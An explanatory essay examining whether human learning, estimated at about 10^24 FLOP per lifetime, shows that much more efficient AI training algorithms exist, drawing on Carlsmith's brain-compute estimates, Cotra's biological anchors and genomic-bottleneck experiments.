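# Human learning as an existence proof of attainable algorithmic efficiency

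## The argument and the terms it uses

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Forecasters care about the amount because it largely determines what training costs, and therefore who can afford to build a given system and when. Human learning offers a comparison. A child becomes a competent adult using one brain over a few decades, and neuroscience allows a rough estimate of how much computation that brain does in that time. Some forecasters treat human learning as an existence proof, meaning an example that shows something is possible. They argue that because brains learn so much with so little computation, a learning method that efficient exists, and AI research might find one as good.

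The argument runs in three steps:

1. A human being starts as an infant and learns to adult competence.
2. In the process the brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros).
3. So some learning procedure reaches human competence with no more computation than that, and research might eventually find one as good for computers.

Human learning is easy to observe, but the 10^24 figure is a loose estimate. The conclusion combines two claims. The first, that an efficient procedure exists, follows from the human example if the count includes everything that went into the learning (evolution's contribution is the most obvious possible omission). The second, that researchers can find such a procedure, is a forecast.

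### Counting computation

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.2 × 10^5 by 1.5 × 10^2 is one FLOP. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the V100, a graphics processor that then sold for about $10,000, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at roughly 4 × 10^17. At full speed, Fugaku would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and a single V100 would take a little over 300 years.

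An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Fugaku is between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the V100. Most estimates about brains are too rough to state more precisely than in orders of magnitude.

Training is the process that gives an AI system its abilities. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes it as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it begins in a random state. It receives perhaps a million pictures, each labelled "dog" or "cat", and after each one the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right answer likelier next time. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, which differs greatly from the compute needed to use the finished network. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP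 on one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. The distinction is less clear for brains, because a brain learns while it runs. Forecasters can therefore multiply the brain's running rate by the length of a childhood and youth, and compare the product with a machine's training compute.

Algorithmic progress is any change in method that lets a system reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, cites a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms in the years after 2012. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by the improvement in methods since a reference date. For example, a developer who uses 10^22 FLOP with a method 44 times as efficient as that of 2012 has used 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP of effective compute by the 2012 standard.

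A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in data removes a fifth of the error. A hundredfold increase then leaves 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of it. Researchers fit such formulas to networks they can afford to train and extrapolate to ones they cannot. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used scaling results of this kind to estimate training compute:

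Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the network does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points the network needs, with K and α fitted to evidence. H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds. It is very short if the network can learn from predicting the next word, and very long if it gets feedback only when a year-long project succeeds or fails. A bigger network does more computation per subjective second and also needs more data. Cotra estimated that a tenfold increase in F raises training compute about a hundredfold.

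Such a formula holds only for the family of methods researchers fitted it to. Algorithmic progress can replace it with a better one, and the human example is supposed to show how much better a formula might get.

### The figure of 10^24 FLOP

The calculation takes two lines:

Time to mature: about 32 years ≈ 10^9 seconds

Computation: 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Nearly all of the uncertainty is in the rate of computation rather than the time. Counting from conception instead of birth makes no material difference, as Cotra points out, and stopping at age 18 instead of 32 would shorten the time by less than half.

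Carlsmith estimated the rate from the brain's signalling. His summary for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which sponsored the work, starts from about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and he saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He consulted more than 30 experts, but he is a philosopher by training, and he stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

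"The equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s" means that a computer working at that rate could, with suitable software, do what the brain does. It doesn't assume that neurons literally multiply and add. Carlsmith's total also has to cover learning, the changes in synapses and cells by which experience alters later behaviour. He judged that plausible models of learning fit within the same range, but he listed this among his significant uncertainties, which matters here because the argument is about learning.

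Over a lifetime of 10^9 seconds, Carlsmith's range becomes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so 10^24 is a reasonable central figure. The true figure could be a couple of orders of magnitude higher or lower, with some chance that it is much higher still. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues for 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper bound, which would limit the lifetime total to 10^23 FLOP. A commenter accepted the post's count of synaptic signals but objected that the brain's activity is highly sparse, and that graphics processors run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way from brains. Carlsmith also mentions very detailed network models of single neurons that could imply 10^21 FLOP/s. A lifetime would then come to 10^30 FLOP, and the efficiency that human learning demonstrates would be a million times lower than the central figure implies.

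### Efficiency with computation and efficiency with data

People often say that humans learn far more efficiently than machines without specifying whether they mean computation or data. A learner is compute-efficient if it needs little computation to reach a given capability, and sample-efficient if it needs little data or experience. A learner can be efficient in one sense and inefficient in the other. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar, the system that the AI company DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, but its training took only about 10^23 FLOP.

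| Learner | Experience | Computation per second of experience | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to age 32 | 10^9 seconds | 10^15 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| AlphaStar | 10^13 seconds | 10^10 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

The third column is the total FLOP divided by the experience. AlphaStar needed 10,000 times as much experience as a person has by 32, but it used 100,000 times less computation per second of experience, so its total was ten times lower. It therefore looks far less efficient than a person when measured by experience alone, but more efficient by total FLOP. The lower total doesn't make AlphaStar the better learner, since it mastered only one game, while a person by 32 has learned a language, a trade and much else.

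A developer can also trade one kind of efficiency for the other. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, also on LessWrong, gives the example of a language model that makes four passes over the same text. The model learns more from each sentence, so its sample efficiency rises, but every extra pass uses more computation. This trade suits a developer with plenty of computers and little text, but it doesn't show that the same capability could have been reached with less computation.

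Much of the scholarly comparison between people and machines concerns data. Frank (2023, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) compares the training sets of language models with the experience of children, who learn to reason flexibly about new tasks from far less data. The gap is large, but it bears only indirectly on the 10^24 argument. Children need fewer words, but whether they also need less computation depends on how much computation the brain does on each word and on everything else it takes in.

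### Where the argument comes from

Comparisons between computers and brains are older than the argument. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of machine intelligence, tried to predict when affordable hardware would match the brain's processing rate. Carlsmith repeats the standard objection: hardware that could run a human-level system is of little use without the software, and in machine learning, producing the software takes compute for training. His own report estimates only the processing rate needed to run such a system.

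Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his analysis of the compute needed to run such a system to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. She defined this as a model whose many copies, running together, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft compares six hypotheses that tie the training requirement to a biological quantity. One uses the total computation in animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. Three others start from the size of the human brain and extrapolate the data needs of the neural networks of 2020, with medians between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. The lowest is the "lifetime anchor", on which training a transformative model should take roughly as much computation as a brain performs between birth and the age of 32, about 10^24 FLOP.

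Cotra was skeptical of the lifetime anchor. Even assuming that a human lifetime was the right comparison, she raised her median by three orders of magnitude, to about 10^27 FLOP, and called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary. Her reasons were that the models of the day already needed much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, that infants may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and that human-made artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their counterparts in nature. She then gave even less probability to the lowest values, because they implied that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and no company had. According to Epoch AI's summary, her final median for this anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of 5%. When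 10^27 or 10^28 is cited as "the lifetime anchor", it is the adjusted figure, not an estimate of the brain's own computation.

These objections count heavily against the idea that the methods of 2020 were nearly as efficient as human learning, but much less against the idea that some later method could be. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, a response to Cotra's report, argues that her reasons for ruling out very low amounts of computation would not apply to one such method, AI that works on the brain's own principles, and that 10^24 FLOP would be "ridiculously cheap" for a technology that changes the world.

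The argument has since appeared in a blunter form, in debates over whether a pause in AI development could last. Its proponents use Carlsmith's central estimate to argue that human-level AI should "eventually" be trainable on only about 10^24 FLOP. They see this as a low bar, because it requires only that algorithmic progress continue until methods match the brain, and they think that progress would be very hard to stop. Because the claim is about what will "eventually" be possible, it gives no date and omits Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, which was about the methods of her time. It also concerns human-level AI rather than transformative AI, although the two are close if developers can run many copies of a human-level system cheaply.

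None of this depends on the rest of Cotra's forecast, because the estimate that a person grows up on something like 10^24 FLOP is the same whenever transformative AI arrives. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds her headline date in the 2050s no longer plausible but credits much of her framework.

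People disagree about whether human learning sets a lower limit on training compute or only shows one level of efficiency that learning has already reached. They also disagree about how soon research could reach that level.

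## What one example of efficient learning proves

Imagine a list of every procedure that could train a computer system to human competence, including procedures nobody has thought of yet. Beside each one stands the computation it needs. Call the smallest number on the list C*. If human learning is on the list and needs B, the smallest number can't be larger than B:

C* ≤ B

With B at about 10^24 FLOP, some procedure can train a human-level system on about 10^24 FLOP or less. This sets only an upper limit on C*, the smallest amount of training compute that would suffice, so C* might be 10^23 FLOP or 10^18. A lower limit would require a proof that covers every possible procedure, and the human example covers only one.

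Carlsmith uses a bridge as an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only similar bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks. You know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you can't work out the theoretical minimum from one bridge's brick count.

Carlsmith then supposes that the old bridge is steel, so you would first have to work out how many bricks could do the steel's job. We are in the same position with the brain, because nobody can count its FLOP directly. He doubts that any single number of FLOP is "equivalent" to the brain, just as no particular number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge, so he looks for FLOP budgets that would be big enough to do the brain's job.

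Because the bound is one-sided, only an underestimate of B is a problem. The claim that 10^24 FLOP is enough remains correct if the true figure is 10^22, but loses its support if the true figure is 10^27. A critic therefore has to find computation that the estimate leaves out. The omission could lie in how the estimate treats the brain's rate of computation, the translation from brains to chips, the starting point of a human life, or the target that forecasters have in mind.

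### Performing a task and learning it

Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s are enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. His examples include reading a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. A machine could do these tasks however it acquired the ability, and he placed no conditions on its training. Multiplying his rate by the length of a childhood and youth therefore assumes that a machine running at that rate could also learn from experience as a child's brain does.

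One part of his work supports this assumption. His main method adds three amounts:

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling

Carlsmith saw some reason to expect learning to need less compute than signalling, partly because a process that unfolds over minutes needs fewer updates per second than one that unfolds over milliseconds. If learning took as much compute as everything else together, the lifetime total would only double, to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Learning would have to take about a hundred times as much compute as everything else to raise the total by two orders of magnitude. He couldn't exclude that, and his summary for Open Philanthropy lists higher compute for learning among the things that could push the rate above 10^17 FLOP/s.

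His other methods give weaker evidence about the compute needed for learning. One of them compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that pace the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s, which he scaled up to the whole brain. But that figure is for running a network that engineers have already trained, and the argument needs the compute used in learning to see. He also scaled up from neural networks that predict the output of the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. This implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole brain, but the retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does. The case that B covers learning therefore rests mostly on the model of cells and synapses, which some of the experts he consulted accepted and others did not.

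### Running the brain's procedure on chips

A FLOP count leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumed that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. He warned that we therefore can't tell directly from his figures which actual computers would match a brain. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

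The brain stores long-term memory where it computes, so when experience strengthens a synapse, the change happens in place. A conventional computer keeps memory and processor apart, so it has to fetch a stored value, change it and send it back. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that this kind of design might create significant overhead. Moving data takes time and energy but no FLOP, so 10^24 could be an accurate count of operations but a poor guide to the time and energy a computer would need. If Fugaku's processors spent 99% of their time waiting for data, it would take about eight years, rather than 29 days, to perform a human lifetime of computation.

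Sparse activity is a different problem, because a program that doesn't take advantage of it can need more FLOP. Carlsmith counted a signal at a synapse only when a neuron fires, at most about once a second. A program that instead recalculated all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal had arrived, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, that would come to 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP over a lifetime. Carlsmith mentions counting by time step rather than by signal as one source of higher estimates.

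Chips that skip inactive synapses would avoid most of this waste, and so would a learning method better suited to existing chips. I think the hardware objection is strong against plans to copy the brain cell by cell on graphics processors, but much weaker against the claim that some efficient learning procedure exists.

The brain also works under constraints that don't apply to computers. It has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from a limited genome and use slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith took these constraints, along with the noise and redundancy among neurons, as signs that even 10^13 FLOP/s might be more than necessary. On balance, he found the arguments for lower figures more compelling than those for higher ones, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that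 it is required.

### What a lifetime starts with and what it produces

A newborn's brain is not a random network. If its inherited structure does much of the work, a lifetime is only the last stage of a longer procedure, and evolution carried out the earlier stages. The inequality then needs a starting point. Write C*(s) for the least computation that leads from a starting point s to human competence. The human case gives

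C*(newborn) ≤ B

For a network that starts at random, the bound is looser:

C*(random) ≤ B + the cost of reaching a start as good as a newborn's

How much must be added to B depends on how much structure people inherit and how developers obtain it. If researchers can write it into a program directly, finding it takes thought and experiments, but the final training run needs no more than B. People also learn from teachers and books, which pass on what many others learned over their lifetimes, but AI developers can use the same books.

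A human lifetime of learning produces one competent adult, but forecasters often have a larger target in mind. Karnofsky asks when AI will be able to automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. No single person can do all of them. If the work takes a thousand kinds of specialist, training each one separately from infancy would take 10^27 FLOP, though a shared general education would reduce that. Exceptional ability could take still more compute. Human upbringing rarely produces a great mathematician, so a procedure that copied human learning faithfully might have to run thousands of times to produce one.

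Copying offsets some of this, because a developer who has trained one excellent system can duplicate it, while every new human expert has to learn from birth. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, the computation in one human lifetime would run a thousand copies for about twelve days. A broader target therefore raises the bound, perhaps by three orders of magnitude or more, but the same argument applies.

### From 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP

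The two ends of Carlsmith's range differ by a factor of 10,000 and lead to very different conclusions. The times below assume that each machine runs at full speed.

| Brain's rate | Lifetime total (B) | One V100 processor | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 3 years | 7 hours |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 300 years | 29 days |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 years | 8 years |

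The argument for better algorithms is very strong if a human lifetime's computation is at the low end of the estimates. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. On the low estimate, that would be thirty human lifetimes of computation, for a system that fell well short of an adult's general competence. On the high estimate, it would be about a three-hundredth of a lifetime. GPT-3's failings might then have come from too little training compute, and the comparison with people would give little reason to think its training method was wasteful.

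At the high end, B can also be too large to prove that any saving is possible. A B of 10^26 FLOP proves that a ten-thousandfold saving is possible if existing methods would need 10^30 FLOP to reach human competence, but it proves no saving if they would need only 10^26.

Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, gives a rough upper bound on the brain's computation. Carlsmith used it to calculate that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^30 FLOP over a lifetime. He didn't treat this as a strict cap, because the brain need not work through operations that resemble FLOP, but he thought matching the brain was unlikely to take more. If B were that high, human learning would still be an existence proof, but it would be of little use for forecasting.

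### Existence and discovery

Even a precise and modest value of B would leave open whether anyone can find the procedure. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online essay, makes the general point that physical possibility doesn't prove engineers will succeed. It recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation that all of humanity's knowledge could fit in a speck about 0.13 millimetres on a side. The storage element in a modern two-terabyte memory card measures 0.6 millimetres on a side and holds only 1/57 of the bits he thought necessary. Human learning is better evidence than Feynman's calculation because it is a working example, but a working example doesn't show engineers how to reproduce it.

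The blog post *How hard is implementing intelligence?* argues that an efficient general AI could probably run on the computers of its day, but that finding an efficient design is much harder than finding any design at all. If poor algorithms were the main obstacle, the argument goes, researchers should occasionally discover a method that needs far less hardware than they already have. Such cases are hard to find. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, for example, both combined new methods with state-of-the-art hardware. On this view, the first human-level system will use far more computation than it theoretically needs, and 10^24 FLOP would matter mainly for how efficient later systems become. The evidence is thin, though, because people seldom try seriously to make old algorithms very efficient when computation is so abundant, as the post acknowledges.

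The fact that evolution found the procedure without any intelligence doesn't show that it is easy to find, because of a selection effect described in the same post. Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however improbable that was, so we can't infer from our existence whether this step happens on many planets or very few. The post treats the brain's tolerance of faults as more encouraging evidence. Brains keep working despite drifting chemical levels, knocks to the head and sometimes the loss of whole regions, which suggests that the algorithm won't need delicate tuning once someone roughly understands it.

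Progress toward even that rough understanding has been slow. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes how the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information. AI researchers don't have to copy the brain. Any other procedure that needs no more than B would do, but the human example offers fewer clues about where to look for one.

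### Engineered devices and natural ones

Comparing past technologies with their natural counterparts might show how often engineers match a natural example once they know it is possible. The results depend heavily on which measure of performance is used.

| Engineered and natural solution | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747-400, wandering albatross | Mass × distance per unit of energy | Albatross 2 to 8 times better |
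| Airbus Zephyr S, wandering albatross | Mass × distance per unit of energy | Aircraft about 50 times better |
| Airbus Zephyr S, monarch butterfly | Distance per unit of energy | Butterfly about 200 times better |
| Solar cells with electrolysis, crops | Share of a year's sunlight stored as fuel or biomass | 10–11% against about 1% |
| Solar panels, fast-growing water plants | Time to repay the cost of construction | Plants about 10,000 times faster |
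| Camera sensor of 2003, human eye | Overall performance for a given power | Eye 1,000 to 10,000 times better |

The flight figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In an earlier version of *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020), the group ranked evolved designs above human ones on mass and distance because of the albatross. It reversed that ranking in a 2022 update after adding the Zephyr S, a very light solar-powered aircraft. The score counts neither the solar energy that the Zephyr collects in flight nor the energy that albatrosses take from the wind. The result therefore depended on one aircraft and one accounting rule, and the group itself calls the comparison weak evidence.

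In the same data, the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross, yet it flew. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, its engine came close to bird muscle in power for its weight. The essay uses the case to argue that a key input can predict when a technology arrives. Flight is only one case, but if learning machines follow the same pattern, a human-level system could arrive once hardware is powerful enough, well before its training is as efficient as human learning.

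For solar energy, Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, first had to make the two processes comparable, because a solar panel delivers current and a plant stores fuel. They assumed that the panel's current splits water to make hydrogen. A commercial panel converts about 18% of sunlight at its peak and 95% of that figure averaged over a year, and the equipment that splits water is about 80% efficient:

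0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14%

Mismatched voltages reduce this to 10 or 11%. Crops typically store no more than 1% of the sunlight's energy over a year, though in short bursts of growth the best plants and algae come within a factor of two or three of the panels' efficiency. Plants also build and reproduce themselves, and evolution selected them for reproductive success, not for stored energy per square metre. Brains also evolved under many demands other than learning with little computation.

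The solar case also shows how a real limit can be established. Blankenship and colleagues cite a maximum efficiency of about 32% for an ordinary solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction. Physicists derived that limit from thermodynamics, not from the best cell or leaf they could find. It applies only to that type of design, and more elaborate cells have a theoretical maximum of 66%.

The figures for cameras and for the construction cost of solar panels come from informal estimates that Cotra used when she adjusted the lifetime anchor. The camera sensor used about ten times the power of an eye, with a tenth of its resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these gaps gives a factor of 10,000, but this probably overstates the eye's advantage, because the eye sees most sharply only at the centre of the visual field. The same estimates suggest that human-made devices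 typically perform 100 to 1,000 times worse than natural ones for the energy or mass they use.

A typical gap of that size is a weak basis for forecasting progress in learning, because it averages over a few devices and depends on the measure chosen for each. It also changes over time. By the same estimates, computer chips became roughly a thousand times more energy-efficient in the two decades after 2000. The examples do show that engineers can outperform a natural solution, as solar cells outperform crops at storing a year's sunlight, and that engineers can work on a problem for a long time without matching nature on every measure. The examples give no reason to expect progress in learning algorithms to stop at 10^24 FLOP, or to be sure that it will reach that level.

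Better evidence would be records of how long engineers took to reach half of nature's performance, then match it, then double it. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed to collect these records for about thirty problems, from jumping to storing energy, but described the project as unfinished and without results.

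## Evidence from biology on what is inherited and what is learned

The strongest objection to the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is that evolution did most of the brain's training over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, childhood learning is only a final adjustment, like fine-tuning a trained language model for customer service, and the lifetime figure leaves out nearly all of the compute. Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^17 times the lifetime figure.

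In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome, not from clever learning. He describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the genome over generations, and learning as a loop inside it that adjusts one brain over one lifetime. Training an artificial network from a random start has to do the work of both loops. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised learning", the standard name for training on labelled examples, might just as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

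### How much a genome can hold

The usual reply is that a genome is too small to contain a trained brain. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a leading AI model fill terabytes.

His 3 gigabytes is about four times too high. DNA has four letters, and two bits are enough to pick out one of four:

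3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 0.75 gigabytes

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) also allows two bits per base pair, and Zador gives a limit of about 1 gigabyte. Patel's figure is the size of a plain text file, which uses eight bits per letter. The corrected figure is smaller, which strengthens his argument. The protein-coding part of the genome comes to only 7.5 to 15 megabytes, but that is too low as a limit on what the genome contributes to the brain, because much of the DNA that controls when and where genes are active lies outside that part.

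Zador compared the genome with a complete list of the brain's connections. To name one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, and the brain has some 10^14 connections:

10^14 × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits ≈ 460 terabytes

A list of the connections in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, and a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons needs about 9 × 10^4, so the table would fit 2,000 times over. The wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has 300 million times as many neurons.

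The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one, the way a file stores a trained network's parameters, but it could still encode a compressed version of them. A short rule can generate a very large network, and short rules may generate some of the networks that perform well. Learning also doesn't have to supply everything the genome leaves out, because a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" determines any number of connections without any experience.

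Genome length is also a poor guide to how much of a brain is innate. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours. Zador infers from such cases that the human genome could have been much larger. He suggests that its small size may help, because it favours general wiring rules over details that suit only one situation.

### Passing skills through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues built an artificial version to test how much skill could pass through it. A large network represents the brain and performs a task. A much smaller network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections,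 and used its imperfect copy as the large network's next starting point. After many rounds, they tested how well the large network performed before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Performance before learning | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
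| Sorting photographs into ten classes | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level | Twice the untrained score |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | Runs, often by tumbling or sliding |

Guessing would score 10% on the digits and the photographs, so a code hundreds of times smaller than a network can carry most of a trained skill, which weakens the reply based on genome size. The human brain would need far more compression than anything in the table. But Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may allow much higher compression ratios.

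It is unclear how far the result extends to richer skills. Networks for narrow tasks have many more parameters than they need, and engineers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared two tasks, parity (whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones) and matching an input to one shown earlier. Under ordinary training, the connections for the matching task were consistently harder to compress. Some abilities may therefore be much easier to encode in a genome than others.

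On the photographs, networks with compressed connections performed better at the start but did not learn faster. From any given level of performance, they improved at the same rate as a network that had started at random and reached that level by training. The advantage didn't always carry over to a new task. A network with an inherited skill at digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with no inheritance, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But when the researchers moved only the first layer of the photograph network to a new task, reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. The simulated cheetah also adapted to 50% stronger gravity faster from compressed connections than from a full copy of a trained network.

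A genome can give a learner a head start, and it can also make the rest of learning more efficient. Newborn humans can do very little, so if inheritance provided only a head start, the amount to add to the lifetime figure might be modest. But a newborn's abilities wouldn't show how much its genome improves later learning.

### What evolution may have found

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that the genome encodes ways of learning as well as innate expectations. An architecture takes little space in the genome if it repeats. The wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of copies of one basic circuit. A developmental programme can also be compact, since growing nerve fibres find their targets by chemical markers on the surface of other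 cells. Zador's most extreme example of a short specification is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules, which leaves almost all of the computation to learning.

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who also responded to Cotra's lifetime anchor, uses this idea to reject the analogy between evolution and training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he instead compares the genome to the code that AI developers write. The table shows both analogies.

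| In biology | If evolution is the training | If the genome is the code |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The training run | The engineers' research |
| Genome | The trained parameters | The program that sets up and runs training |
| Learning in one lifetime | A last adjustment | The training run |
| Adult | The finished system | The finished system |

The genome arithmetic fits the right-hand column better, though Shuvaev's experiments show that a small file could contain some of both.

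Patel similarly thinks that evolution found something like the brain's hyperparameters (settings, such as the number of layers, that developers choose before training) and its loss functions. A loss function is the score that training is meant to improve, such as how often a network mislabels a picture. The emphasis on loss functions comes from Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, who explained it to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI researchers tend to use one mathematically simple loss function, such as accuracy at predicting the next word. Marblestone's "hunch" is that the brain has many, for different regions and stages of development, and that together they work as a curriculum.

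He builds on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, begins with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, in older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and its own crude senses. If something small and dark skitters towards you, an innate circuit makes you flinch. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch from whatever came just before it. Because it can draw on the whole model of the world, the word "spider" alone may later make you flinch. The genome had to specify the reaction to a skittering shape and a way of learning to predict it, but nothing about words. Patel remarks that a reward function may be one line of code, so even a thousand of them would take up very little space.

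Marblestone's main evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found far more varied cells in the steering regions than in the cortex. He reasons that innate circuits need distinctive cells so that the right neurons can recognise each other without learning, while a learning system can repeat a standard pattern. He adds that very few genes separate humans from chimpanzees. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, cites the view that a human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain. Both points suggest that most of the specification is much older than human intelligence.

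The cell surveys show where innate wiring is concentrated, but they don't show that this wiring makes learning efficient. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, hunger and body temperature, which could explain much of the variety of cells there. Byrnes expected developers to work out the brain's learning algorithm but largely ignore its reward system and use simple rewards instead. If Marblestone is right, a system built that way could have the brain's learning rule and still need much more computation than a child does.

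### Inborn skills, missing senses and new skills

Experiments with animals show that elaborate skills can be innate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also cites turtle hatchlings that head for the sea and human responses to face-like shapes before birth.

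Zador explains why evolution would favour innate abilities. If two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level from birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to better performance in the end, for instance because conditions change too fast for evolution to track.

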